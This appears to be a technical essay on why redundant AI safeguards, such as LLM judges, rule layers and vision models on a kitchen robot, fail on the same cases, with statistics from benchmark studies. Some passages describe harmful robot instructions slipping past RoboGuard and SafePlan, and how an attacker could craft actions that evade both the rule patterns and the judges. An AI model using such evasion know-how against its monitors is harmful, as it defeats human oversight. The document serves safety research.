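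Hardware checklists have been adapted to software before. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They used a checklist descended from Humphreys's to score eight identical processors twice, once for hardware and once for software. For the software, they widened the range of possible β values to 0.1–99.9% and gave more weight to diversity and human error. The hardware β was 4.5% and the software β was 42.9%.

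Most of the difference comes from the questions on separation and software diversity. The processors earned the best possible mark for separation as hardware but nearly the worst as software, because identical programs are still identical when they run in different cabinets. The processors also scored badly on software diversity. These two answers account for 79% of the software β. Bao and colleagues call their method a preliminary solution, and the software was conventional rather than learned.

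A similar translation is possible for learned safeguards. The table pairs each Annex D group with something that A and B might share.

| Annex D group | Learned counterpart | Question about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Sensor feed | Do both depend on the same camera or object detector? |
| Diversity and redundancy | Base model, training data, labels | Do they use different model families, with different data and different people labelling it? |
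| Complexity and maturity | Model version | How long have these exact versions been in service? |
| Assessment and analysis | Prompt or safety specification | Has anyone looked for hazards that the written specification omits? |
| Procedures | Update process | Does the team update one safeguard at a time and retest the pair in between? |
| Competence | Development team | Did different people build them, and does someone know what they share? |
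| Environmental control | Operational profile | Does the robot work only in conditions that the tests covered? |
| Environmental testing | Sensor feed, wording of requests | Has the team tested both with steam, glare and unusual instructions? |

The sensor feed is easy to overlook. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that different models in a group of AI agents will still fail together if they all read the same faulty evidence. In the kitchen, A reads only text, but that text describes objects that the robot's perception model has identified, perhaps from the same camera B uses. If steam makes the plastic tray look like metal, A approves a plan to put a metal tray on the ring, and B sees a metal tray and lets the arm continue.

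A shared safety specification can cause safeguards to fail together even if they share no software. Suppose an engineer writes a list of kitchen hazards and forgets plastic on hot surfaces. One colleague pastes the list into A's prompt, and another gives it to the people who label B's training images. Both safeguards then treat the tray as harmless. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a software inventory will never include this kind of specification error.

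The nuclear industry has a more developed vocabulary for such differences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory how much diversity a digital safety system needs. The laboratory surveyed reactors, aircraft, spacecraft, chemical plants and railways. The result, NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), sorts diversity into seven attributes: design, manufacturer, processing equipment, function, life cycle, logic and signal. It then groups them into three strategies according to how far the technologies differ:

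- Strategy A pairs fundamentally different technologies, such as a digital system with an analogue one. The Sizewell plant in Britain does this.
- Strategy B uses different approaches within one technology, such as a general-purpose processor and a programmable logic chip.
- Strategy C uses variants of one approach, such as two makes of processor.

Two language models from different companies would come closest to Strategy C. Pairing the scene monitor with a fixed rule that stops the gripper from releasing anything above a ring when a temperature sensor shows the ring is hot would be closer to Strategy A. The rule would also block some harmless actions, such as putting a pan back on the ring. Changing the technology alone isn't enough, because all three strategies also call for different design organisations, different functions and different measured signals.

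Ghanem and Al-Bander quantify a similar ranking by assigning a β to each degree of sharing between an AI reviewer and the system it reviews. The last column shows their values applied to the kitchen.

| What the two systems share | Assigned β | Joint miss rate if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | 90% | 4.5% |
| Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | 70% | 3.5% |
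| Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | 46% | 2.4% |
| No shared learned component, with a separate data path | 5% | 0.48% |

Only the 46% is based on a measurement, the one from the language-model judges. The 5% is the top of the IEC 61508 range for logic, and it assumes that a conventional program checks the important points. Such a program helps only with hazards it was written to check. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cap the grade at the second row when a vendor won't disclose what its model is built on, which is a sensible rule for robot builders who buy their models.

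Govardhan Rao and colleagues wanted a checklist that could accommodate new technology, and the 33 questions they added mostly concern people and programmable controllers. Several questions on their full list of 70 suit learned safeguards well. One is whether different groups developed the redundant systems from separate requirements. Another is whether someone finds the root cause of every failure and inspects similar items for the same weakness. In the kitchen, that inspection would mean testing A on every case that B has missed.

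Their scoring makes it easy to add questions. They sort their 70 questions into ten groups. A group scores 1 if all its answers are favourable, 5 if at least half are, and 10 otherwise. They divide the total by 100 and multiply it by a ceiling of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the organisation's safety culture. Their example, a system that protects against excess pressure, scores 56 with a ceiling of 10%, which gives a β of 5.6%.

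For learned safeguards, this formula has two problems. First, even the worst answers can't produce a β above 30%, which is below both the 46% inferred from language-model judges and the 43% that Bao and colleagues calculated for identical software. Second, an answer of "not applicable" counts as favourable. Many questions about cables and circuit boards don't apply to a neural network, so a learned safeguard would get credit for defences it doesn't have.

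The checklist's weights may also need to change. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) found in historical railway data that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failures, although IEC 61508 emphasises design. For a robot, the equivalent factors are prompt edits, model updates and dirty lenses, all of which can arise after the design review.

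A list of shared parts will still miss safeguards that have no parts in common but fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows a way to look for these. It marks which of seven possible failure conditions affect each of seven AI safety techniques. Three techniques that train a model on feedback, whether from people, another AI system or a weaker supervisor, share almost all their failure conditions. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, share only one clear failure condition. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as highly exploratory. It rests on argument and concerns general-purpose AI systems, not robots.

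The same grid works for a kitchen. The rows would be safeguards A and B, and the columns would be conditions such as steam, clear glass, vague instructions and a hazard missing from the specification. Any condition marked for both safeguards could cause them to miss the same hazard, so it is a good place to start testing.

### What standards require

IEC 61508 gives little help with learned components. Its 2010 software part does not recommend AI for fault correction, according to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020). The review *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) matched published methods for testing neural networks to the properties that part calls for, and found no methods for defence against common-cause failure.

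Standards bodies have since started to fill the gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI used inside safety functions, as well as conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. A robot with safeguards A, B and C has both. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides guidance and sets no requirements.

The requirements are to come in a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, lists risk factors, methods and architectures in that part's scope but does not mention common-cause failure. Part 3, which contains examples (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*), was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Part 1 is meant to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. For many robots, that means returning to IEC 61508, whose only table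 of betas is for hardware.

Road vehicles have a separate document, PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which includes a clause on applying ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, to AI systems. ISO 26262 already requires an analysis of dependent failures, meaning failures whose joint probability differs from the product of their individual probabilities. Developers must identify the shared causes and show that the design deals with them. A team could do this for two learned safeguards without estimating β.

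### Scores without failure data

None of these scores has been calibrated against failure data for learned safeguards. A critic could fairly argue that a checklist β is therefore only an opinion expressed as a percentage, and that it may do harm if a designer uses it to justify a smaller margin. SINTEF's field data support this criticism, since they pointed to betas above the hardware checklist's 10% maximum. The error could be much larger for learned components, given the gap between 5% and 46%.

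NRC's report concedes much of this, stating that the effect of diversity "cannot be quantitatively determined at present" and that nobody can prove mathematically that deliberate differences make systems fail independently. It still defends a qualitative review, because diversity evidently helps and no better method exists. That is a reasonable defence of asking the checklist's questions, but it doesn't justify awarding points for the answers. If a review finds that A and B share a camera, the team can fit a second one without calculating a score.

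A checklist score can also serve as a prior, an initial estimate that test results then correct. Suppose the checklist gives A and B a β of 10%, which implies that B should miss about 14% of the demands that A misses. To test this, the team collects 40 demands that A has missed and runs B on them. If A misses 5% of hazardous demands, collecting those 40 takes about 800 demands. If B misses 20 of the 40 instead of the expected six or so, the true β is probably nearer 50%, and the team should discard the score.

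Before such a test, a shared base model or camera is a good reason to assume a high β, but different vendors are a poor reason to assume a low one, because the nine judges came from seven model families and their errors still overlapped heavily. A designer who needs a figure before any paired tests would do better to start near 50% than at Annex D's 5%, and to plan for two or three joint misses a year in the kitchen instead of one every two years.

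## Why do separately built safeguards fail on the same cases?

Software engineers once hoped that developing programs separately would make their failures independent. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same requirements without consulting each other, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, most of them will rarely be wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption on conventional software written by students, but the theory used to explain such results also applies to learned safeguards.

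### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. A program entered the study once it had passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

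The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

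Some pairs overlapped far more than that average suggests. In one pair, written at universities on opposite sides of the country, the Virginia program failed 323 times and the Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect 0.3 shared failures. Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on, which is the most overlap possible given their individual failure rates.

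Identical mistakes were neither necessary nor sufficient for joint failure. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. This error caused 71 to 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many joint failures came from faults with no obvious resemblance, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. These faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for that particular input.

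The reply answered Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. These critics argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom exercise, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA study of six programs that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson responded that the study had not reported how often the programs failed together, which a count of identical faults doesn't reveal. They also objected that the study's 64-page specification dictated the algorithms and so left little room for diversity.

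The critics were right that these were small student programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. But a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Redundancy still helped, even though the programs did not fail independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were, on average, about ten times more reliable than single programs. However, some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

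Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI. They admitted 48 programs, written from the original specification in three programming languages by various models and coding tools. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against an expected 115. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had seen no ambiguity behind the common faults in their experiment, and blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis.

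### Cases of unequal difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows how programs developed independently can still have dependent failures. Its model assigns each case x a difficulty, θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program written for the job will fail on it. In the kitchen, θ(x) would be the probability that a newly built safeguard misses hazardous demand x.

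Suppose that two safeguards come from the same kind of development process, and neither team influences the other. On any one demand, their misses are independent, so both miss with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all the demands the robot meets, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the square of the average miss rate, which would be the joint miss rate if the safeguards failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across cases. A variance can't be negative, so in this model the joint miss rate is never below the independent one. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two rates are equal only if every case is equally difficult, apart from cases that never occur.

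Suppose that 90% of hazardous demands are easy and 10% are hard, perhaps because steam or glare obscures the scene:

| Demands | Share of demands | Each safeguard misses | Both miss | Contribution to joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.81% | 1.68% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.69% | 1.69% |

Each safeguard still misses 5% overall, but the joint miss rate is 1.69% instead of 0.25%. At 100 hazardous demands a year, that is about seven joint misses every four years instead of one.

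When A misses a demand, the demand was probably hard. Hard demands make up only 10% of all demands but 82% of those A misses. B therefore misses about 34% of the demands that A misses, even though the two safeguards share no parts and neither affects the other.

The model describes an average over all the safeguards that a development process might produce, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that θ(x) is almost impossible to estimate for ordinary software, because estimating it requires many separately written programs for the same job. This is easier for learned safeguards, because a team could run 20 available vision-language models on the same kitchen images and count how many miss each hazard. The counts would show which hazards are hard for current models, although those models may share training data.

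### Making the hard cases different

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both teams find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. The joint miss rate becomes

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B as well. The covariance is negative if those demands tend to be easier than average for B, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

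In the kitchen example, suppose that each safeguard still finds 10% of demands hard, with the same miss rates as before, but not necessarily the same 10%:

| Overlap between the hard demands | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Identical | 1.69% |
| Half of them in common | 0.89% |
| A tenth of them in common, as expected by chance | 0.25% |
| None in common | 0.09% |

The bottom row applies only if B does well on the demands that A fails on. A temperature sensor might do this when steam obscures the scene, but a second camera model probably wouldn't. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one in a second experiment, but the second experiment was rather contrived. Detecting the negative correlation also took 42 programs,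 far more than any ordinary project would have.

Diversity can also reduce accuracy too much. If the more unusual method produces a much worse safeguard, its extra misses can outweigh the benefit of having fewer misses in common. Littlewood and colleagues add that, for a majority vote, three different methods can even do worse than one method used three times.

### Shared training and model families

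Language models often learn from much of the same public text, and some are adapted from the same base model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for traits that predict shared errors, using multiple-choice answers from 420 entries on two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's and Stanford's Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace, compared with 13% expected by chance. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

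The table shows how many percentage points each trait added to that agreement. The accuracy row compares two models of average accuracy with two that are each one standard deviation above the mean.

| Trait of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not tested |
| Both more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Better models therefore tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Different company names also did not guarantee different mistakes. A Google model and one from Writer, another vendor, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

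These percentages measure how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer, not how often both are wrong, so they can't serve as joint miss rates for safeguards. A safeguard that can only stop or allow an action has one way to miss, so two that miss the same demand always give the same wrong answer. The ranking of traits is more useful, but it also varies between tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors were strongly correlated, at 0.60 to 0.69 after adjusting for the size of the quantities, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Errors in the answer key can also make models look wrong together, although they were not the main source of the correlation in this study.

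Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. They had 15 models judge whether written claims were true, and measured how often two of them accepted the same false claim. If p_A and p_B are the two error rates, and φ (phi) is the correlation between the two yes-or-no records of errors, then

P(both err) = p_A p_B + φ√[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)].

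The first term is the overlap expected under independence, and the second is the excess. The kitchen example with identical hard cases has a φ of 0.30.

Gorbett and colleagues mostly judged the models by probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered φ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, φ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models were paired mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

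This result probably understates the value of diversity for more accurate safeguards. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors in the study, but it would account for most of them if each safeguard missed only 5% of demands. Lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 would then reduce the joint miss rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. But if the model from the other family missed 10% of demands, the joint miss rate would rise to 2.2% even with the lower φ, making the robot less safe.

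Probes, which read a model's internal activity, produced fewer shared errors than written answers did (9.1% against 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated between models as those in the written answers.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. A kitchen team could test A and B with opposite statements about the same tray and ring. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It would reveal little about a safeguard trained to be consistent, which would rarely accept both claims.

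### The same input

When safeguards fail together on a shared input, slightly changing that input can sometimes help, even without changing the software. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs that had made some of the 1986 programs fail, then reran the programs on the altered inputs. Depending on the fault, the chance of failing again ranged from 0% to 99%.

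For the kitchen robot, a second camera at a different angle might let B recognise a tray that glare had hidden from the first. The extra camera would not help if B's training data labelled plastic on a hot ring as harmless. Deliberately blurring or blocking a camera can show which of these weaknesses a pair of safeguards has.

### The same safety specification

The clearest example from robotics concerns RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots that a language model directs. RoboGuard first uses a language model to turn general safety rules into a specification for the current scene, written in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, eventually or never happen. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against that specification.

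Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, tested RoboGuard on simulated tasks. RoboGuard let harmful plans through for four of 70 purely harmful instructions and nine of 97 longer ones, most of which mixed harmless requests with a harmful one. Every harmful plan that passed traced back to an incorrect specification.

In one case, an instruction would have left an oven running with its door open, and the model wrote a rule that forbade the robot to turn the oven *off*. In another, an attacker wanted the robot to unplug a carbon monoxide detector and put it on a closet shelf. The specification prohibited switching the detector off but required it to end up on the shelf. The checking software approved both plans because they satisfied the specifications it was given.

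The second stage, the checker, could not catch these errors because it had no other source of information about what was dangerous. It will approve a harmful plan whenever the specification permits it, so an analyst should count RoboGuard as one safeguard against a wrong specification and should not multiply the miss rates of its stages.

SafePlan, another system in the same tests, has more stages but a similar weakness. Its first stage screens the instruction, and its later stages check the plan against a specification that no stage checks for safety. When the screening accepted the detector request as a routine audit, the later stages treated moving the detector as the goal. SafePlan let through two of the 70 harmful instructions and five of the 97 longer ones.

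Taheri and colleagues designed an alternative, RuleGraph, which checks each part of the instruction, then the resulting goal, and finally compares candidate plans with separate safety rules. No attack succeeded in either set of tests. Every system in those tests used the same language model, GPT-4o, for all its components, so checks that share a base model don't necessarily all fail together. The questions put to the model matter too. But 167 instructions are too few to show that RuleGraph's failure rate is close to zero, and a hazard that GPT-4o doesn't recognise at all could still pass every check.

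If A's prompt and B's training labels were based on the same list of kitchen hazards, both safeguards could miss a hazard that the list left out. If two people instead wrote separate lists from the robot's accident records and intended uses, the second safeguard might catch what the first list left out. Both people could still overlook the same unusual hazard.

### Telling difficulty from a shared cause

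A record of misses can show that two safeguards fail together, but not why. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. When they fitted a model that gave each question its own difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some pairs' correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

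The difficulty estimates came from the models' own errors, so they can hide other causes of shared errors. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, because any question that all of them got wrong looked hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that if difficulty can vary by both model and question, some set of difficulties can account for any pattern of joint errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of AI judges that screen software agents' actions, attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap to difficulty, depending on the method.

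The cause of the overlap matters when deciding what to add to an existing pair of safeguards, though not when estimating the pair's joint miss rate. Suppose A and B have a joint miss rate of 1.69% in tests, and the team is considering a third safeguard that also misses 5% of demands. If the overlap comes from the hard and easy demands in the earlier example, and the same demands are hard for the third safeguard, adding it lowers the joint rate to 0.69%. If the overlap comes from a shared event that would also defeat the third safeguard, such as a failure of the one camera they all use, the rate falls only to 1.57%. In that case, a second camera would be a better addition than a third model.

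## Which statistics measure joint failure, and what have they found?

The common measures of joint failure all come from four counts: the cases missed by both safeguards, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Getting these counts requires running both safeguards on the same cases and recording both verdicts for each case.

The most useful counts come from software agents, not robots. Yang assembled 560 dangerous actions that a language model with access to a computer might attempt, such as commands that destroy data or expose passwords. Several safeguards judged each action from its text. Two of them were Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, language models from the company Anthropic:

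| | Opus missed | Opus caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku missed | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Haiku caught | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

Each judge missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about six of the same actions, or 1.1%. Both missed the same 29, or 5.2%.

### Four ways to express the overlap

The simplest measure divides the number of observed joint misses by the number expected if the safeguards failed independently. For Haiku and Opus, this ratio is 4.7. The maximum ratio depends on how accurate the safeguards are. A ratio of 2 means complete overlap if each safeguard misses half of cases, but very little overlap if each misses 5%, because complete overlap would then give a ratio of 20.

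The conditional miss rate is the share of one safeguard's misses that the other also misses. Opus missed 29 of the 59 actions that Haiku missed, or 49%. The rate is easy to interpret, but a high value may only mean that the second safeguard is poor. A safeguard that misses half of everything will miss about half of the other's misses, even if the two are independent. The value also depends on whose misses are used as the denominator when the two miss rates differ. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by always starting from the more accurate model and reporting the share of its errors that the other exposes. Their probes exposed about 40% on average, compared with 51% for Haiku and Opus.

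Phi, the correlation between the two records of misses, follows from the same counts:

φ = (joint miss rate − p_A p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)].

It is 0.43 for Haiku and Opus. Phi can reach 1 only if both safeguards have the same miss rate. Otherwise, if p_A is the lower rate, its maximum is

φ_max = √[p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A))].

If A misses 5% of demands and B misses 20%, phi can't exceed 0.46, even if B misses everything that A misses. For this pair, a phi of 0.4 would mean that B misses nearly everything A misses, though the value would look moderate.

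The odds that Opus missed an action were 29 to 30 when Haiku had missed it and 30 to 471 when Haiku had caught it. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 15. Unequal miss rates limit phi but not the odds ratio. However, the odds ratio becomes infinite if one safeguard misses only actions that the other also misses, and it doesn't measure how often both miss the same action.

These measures can rank two pairs of safeguards in opposite orders. Yang's fourth judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, missed eight of the 560 actions, and Haiku missed six of those eight.

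| Measure | Haiku and Opus | GPT-5.5 and Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses | 29 (5.2%) | 6 (1.1%) |
| Ratio to the number expected | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Share of the better judge's misses that the other shares | 49% | 75% |
| Phi | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Highest possible phi | 1 | 0.35 |
| Odds ratio | 15 | 28 |

GPT-5.5 and Haiku look less related than Haiku and Opus by phi, but more related by the other measures of overlap. GPT-5.5 and Haiku would still be the safer pair, because they let through about a fifth as many dangerous actions. A team should therefore look at the joint miss rate first and use the measures of overlap to explain it. Publishing all four counts is even better, because readers can calculate all of these measures from them.

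### A rule layer and four judges

Yang's full collection has 1,119 actions: 560 that a safeguard should block, 180 that deserve only a warning, and 379 safe ones for counting false alarms. The actions come from three sets. Developers had used 300 to tune a layer of rules. The same project team later wrote another 630 and patched the rules when a case exposed a gap. The remaining 189 cover areas that the rules were not written for, such as cloud services and databases.

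The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns and uses no language model. Four language models served as judges: Haiku, Opus and Sonnet from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5. Each saw the proposed action, rated it on five kinds of risk and gave a verdict. Yang hid each case's human-written description from them because it often named the danger. Another judge, from DeepSeek, missed five cases in the cloud set without the descriptions and none with them.

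The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 13.4%, so they were less accurate than Haiku, Opus or GPT-5.5. But the rules and Opus had only seven misses in common, or 1.3% of the actions, close to the eight expected if they failed independently. Across the four pairings of the rules with a judge, phi ranged from −0.04 to 0.04. Across the six pairs of judges, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, and all six correlations were statistically significant.

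Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang ran the DeepSeek judge on 431 of the dangerous actions, and its phi coefficient with each of the other four judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.44.

A safeguard's own miss rate was also a poor guide to what it added to the others. Yang gave the rule layer an extra pack of rules for cloud services, which reduced its miss rate by 20%. But when combined with any three of the judges, the larger rule set let through exactly the same actions as before, because the judges already caught every additional action it caught. The same could happen in the kitchen if a team improved A by training it on hazards that B already recognises.

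When Yang collected the judges' verdicts again, the rules still showed almost no correlation with the judges, and the judges still overlapped heavily with each other. Individual miss rates changed, however. Opus 4.8 missed 72 actions in one collection and 48 in another, although its operator had recorded the same version for both.

The results were less favourable on a set of 558 risky shell commands from another research team. Every safeguard missed most of the commands, and the rules missed 431. The overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. Much of that overlap came from commands that were hard for every safeguard, so using a different kind of safeguard does not guarantee different failures.

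### Equivalent layers

Yang also proposes a way to express how many independent safeguards a stack is worth. For two safeguards, let g be the square root of the product of their miss rates, which is their geometric mean. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

This is the number of independent safeguards, each with a miss rate of g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. A single judge with Haiku's miss rate would let through 10.5% of the actions, and two independent ones would let through 1.1%. Haiku and Opus together let through 5.2%, so they are equivalent to 1.32 independent layers. The rules and Opus are equivalent to 2.06, which is more than two because they had fewer joint misses than independence predicts.

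Complete overlap gives a value of 1 only when the miss rates are equal. Otherwise, the lowest possible value, or floor, is

ln(lower miss rate) / ln(g).

For the rules and Opus on all 560 dangerous actions, the floor is 1.06, so a value of 2.06 is informative. The measure is much less useful on the cloud set, where the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%) and Opus missed one, which the rules also missed. This is the most overlap possible, yet the pair counts as 1.75 layers, exactly its floor, and phi is only 0.10, its maximum. One joint miss is far too few to show a general pattern, but it shows that complete overlap can look like near-independence.

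The 52.9% miss rate is a problem even without any correlation, because an independent safeguard with that rate would still let through about half of what its partner misses. A rule layer for a kitchen robot would have the same weakness on any hazard its designers hadn't considered.

### When the verdict is to ask a person

The judges could also answer "review", which means a person should decide. The counts above treat this as a catch, which is reasonable only if someone is available to respond and nothing happens in the meantime.

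GPT-5.5 chose review for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges each did so for two to 17. If review verdicts count as misses, GPT-5.5's miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%, close to Opus's. Its joint misses with Haiku rise from six to 31, or from 1.1% to 5.5% of the actions. Joint misses by Haiku and Opus rise much less, from 29 to 35, so the pair of GPT-5.5 and Haiku, which had looked five times safer, is then only slightly safer.

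Yang found five conclusions that changed with this choice:

| Conclusion | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Actions that GPT-5.5 catches after the other three judges miss them | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for pairs that include GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
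| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Counting deferrals to review as catches favoured GPT-5.5 every time, because it deferred most often. For a robot, whether a deferral should count as a catch depends on what the arm does while it waits. When B is unsure about the tray, it prevents the harm if the arm stops until someone answers. If the arm keeps moving after B sends a message to a phone, the deferral should count as a miss.

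### Why independence was not established

The low correlation between the rules and the judges does not prove that they fail independently, because with so few joint misses, a real association could easily go undetected. Yang therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any association large enough to matter. A pair passed only if the 90% confidence interval for its odds ratio lay entirely between 0.5 and 2.

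| Rules paired with | Joint misses | Odds ratio | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2.19 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Haiku | 9 | 1.19 | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Opus | 7 | 0.86 | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Sonnet | 10 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 1.35 |

None of the four pairs passed, and three had too little data to pass even if their true odds ratio had been 1. Yang also tried a looser test, which required phi below 0.30. All four pairs passed it, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio is above 8, so Yang rightly concluded that the looser test could not certify anything.

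Combining the three sets of actions can also hide an association. Most of the rule layer's misses came from the cloud set, where Opus missed only one action. Opus missed more in the other two sets, where the rules did well, so the pooled number of joint misses is low. When Yang compared actions only within the same set, the odds ratio for the rules and Opus rose from 0.86 to 2.18. That increase could be chance (p = 0.17), but a robot whose hazards resemble only one of the sets could have more joint misses than we would expect from the pooled figure.

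In these tests, nobody tried to defeat the safeguards. Someone who knew the 174 patterns could write a dangerous action that avoided all of them, then look for wording that the judges would also accept.

### From joint misses to a per-demand beta

The four counts also give the per-demand beta. The model is the same as before, with a shared event on a fraction c of demands, except that the safeguards now have separate independent miss rates, q_A and q_B. A safeguard catches a demand only if the shared event doesn't happen and it doesn't miss for its own reasons, so

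1 − p_A = (1 − c)(1 − q_A)

1 − p_B = (1 − c)(1 − q_B)

share that both catch = (1 − c)(1 − q_A)(1 − q_B).

Multiplying the first two lines together gives (1 − c) times the third. The share that both catch also equals 1 − p_A − p_B + joint, where "joint" is the joint miss rate. Substituting this and solving for c gives

c = (joint − p_A p_B) / (1 − p_A − p_B + joint).

For Haiku and Opus, c is (0.0518 − 0.0111) / (1 − 0.2107 + 0.0518), or 4.8%. Dividing c by the miss rate of 10.5% gives a per-demand beta of 0.46. In this model, the shared event accounts for about 27 of the 29 joint misses, and the other two are coincidences.

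The same calculation works for the other pairs. Where the miss rates differ, beta is the share of the more accurate safeguard's misses.

| Pair | Joint misses | Expected if independent | Per-demand beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 6.2 | 46% |
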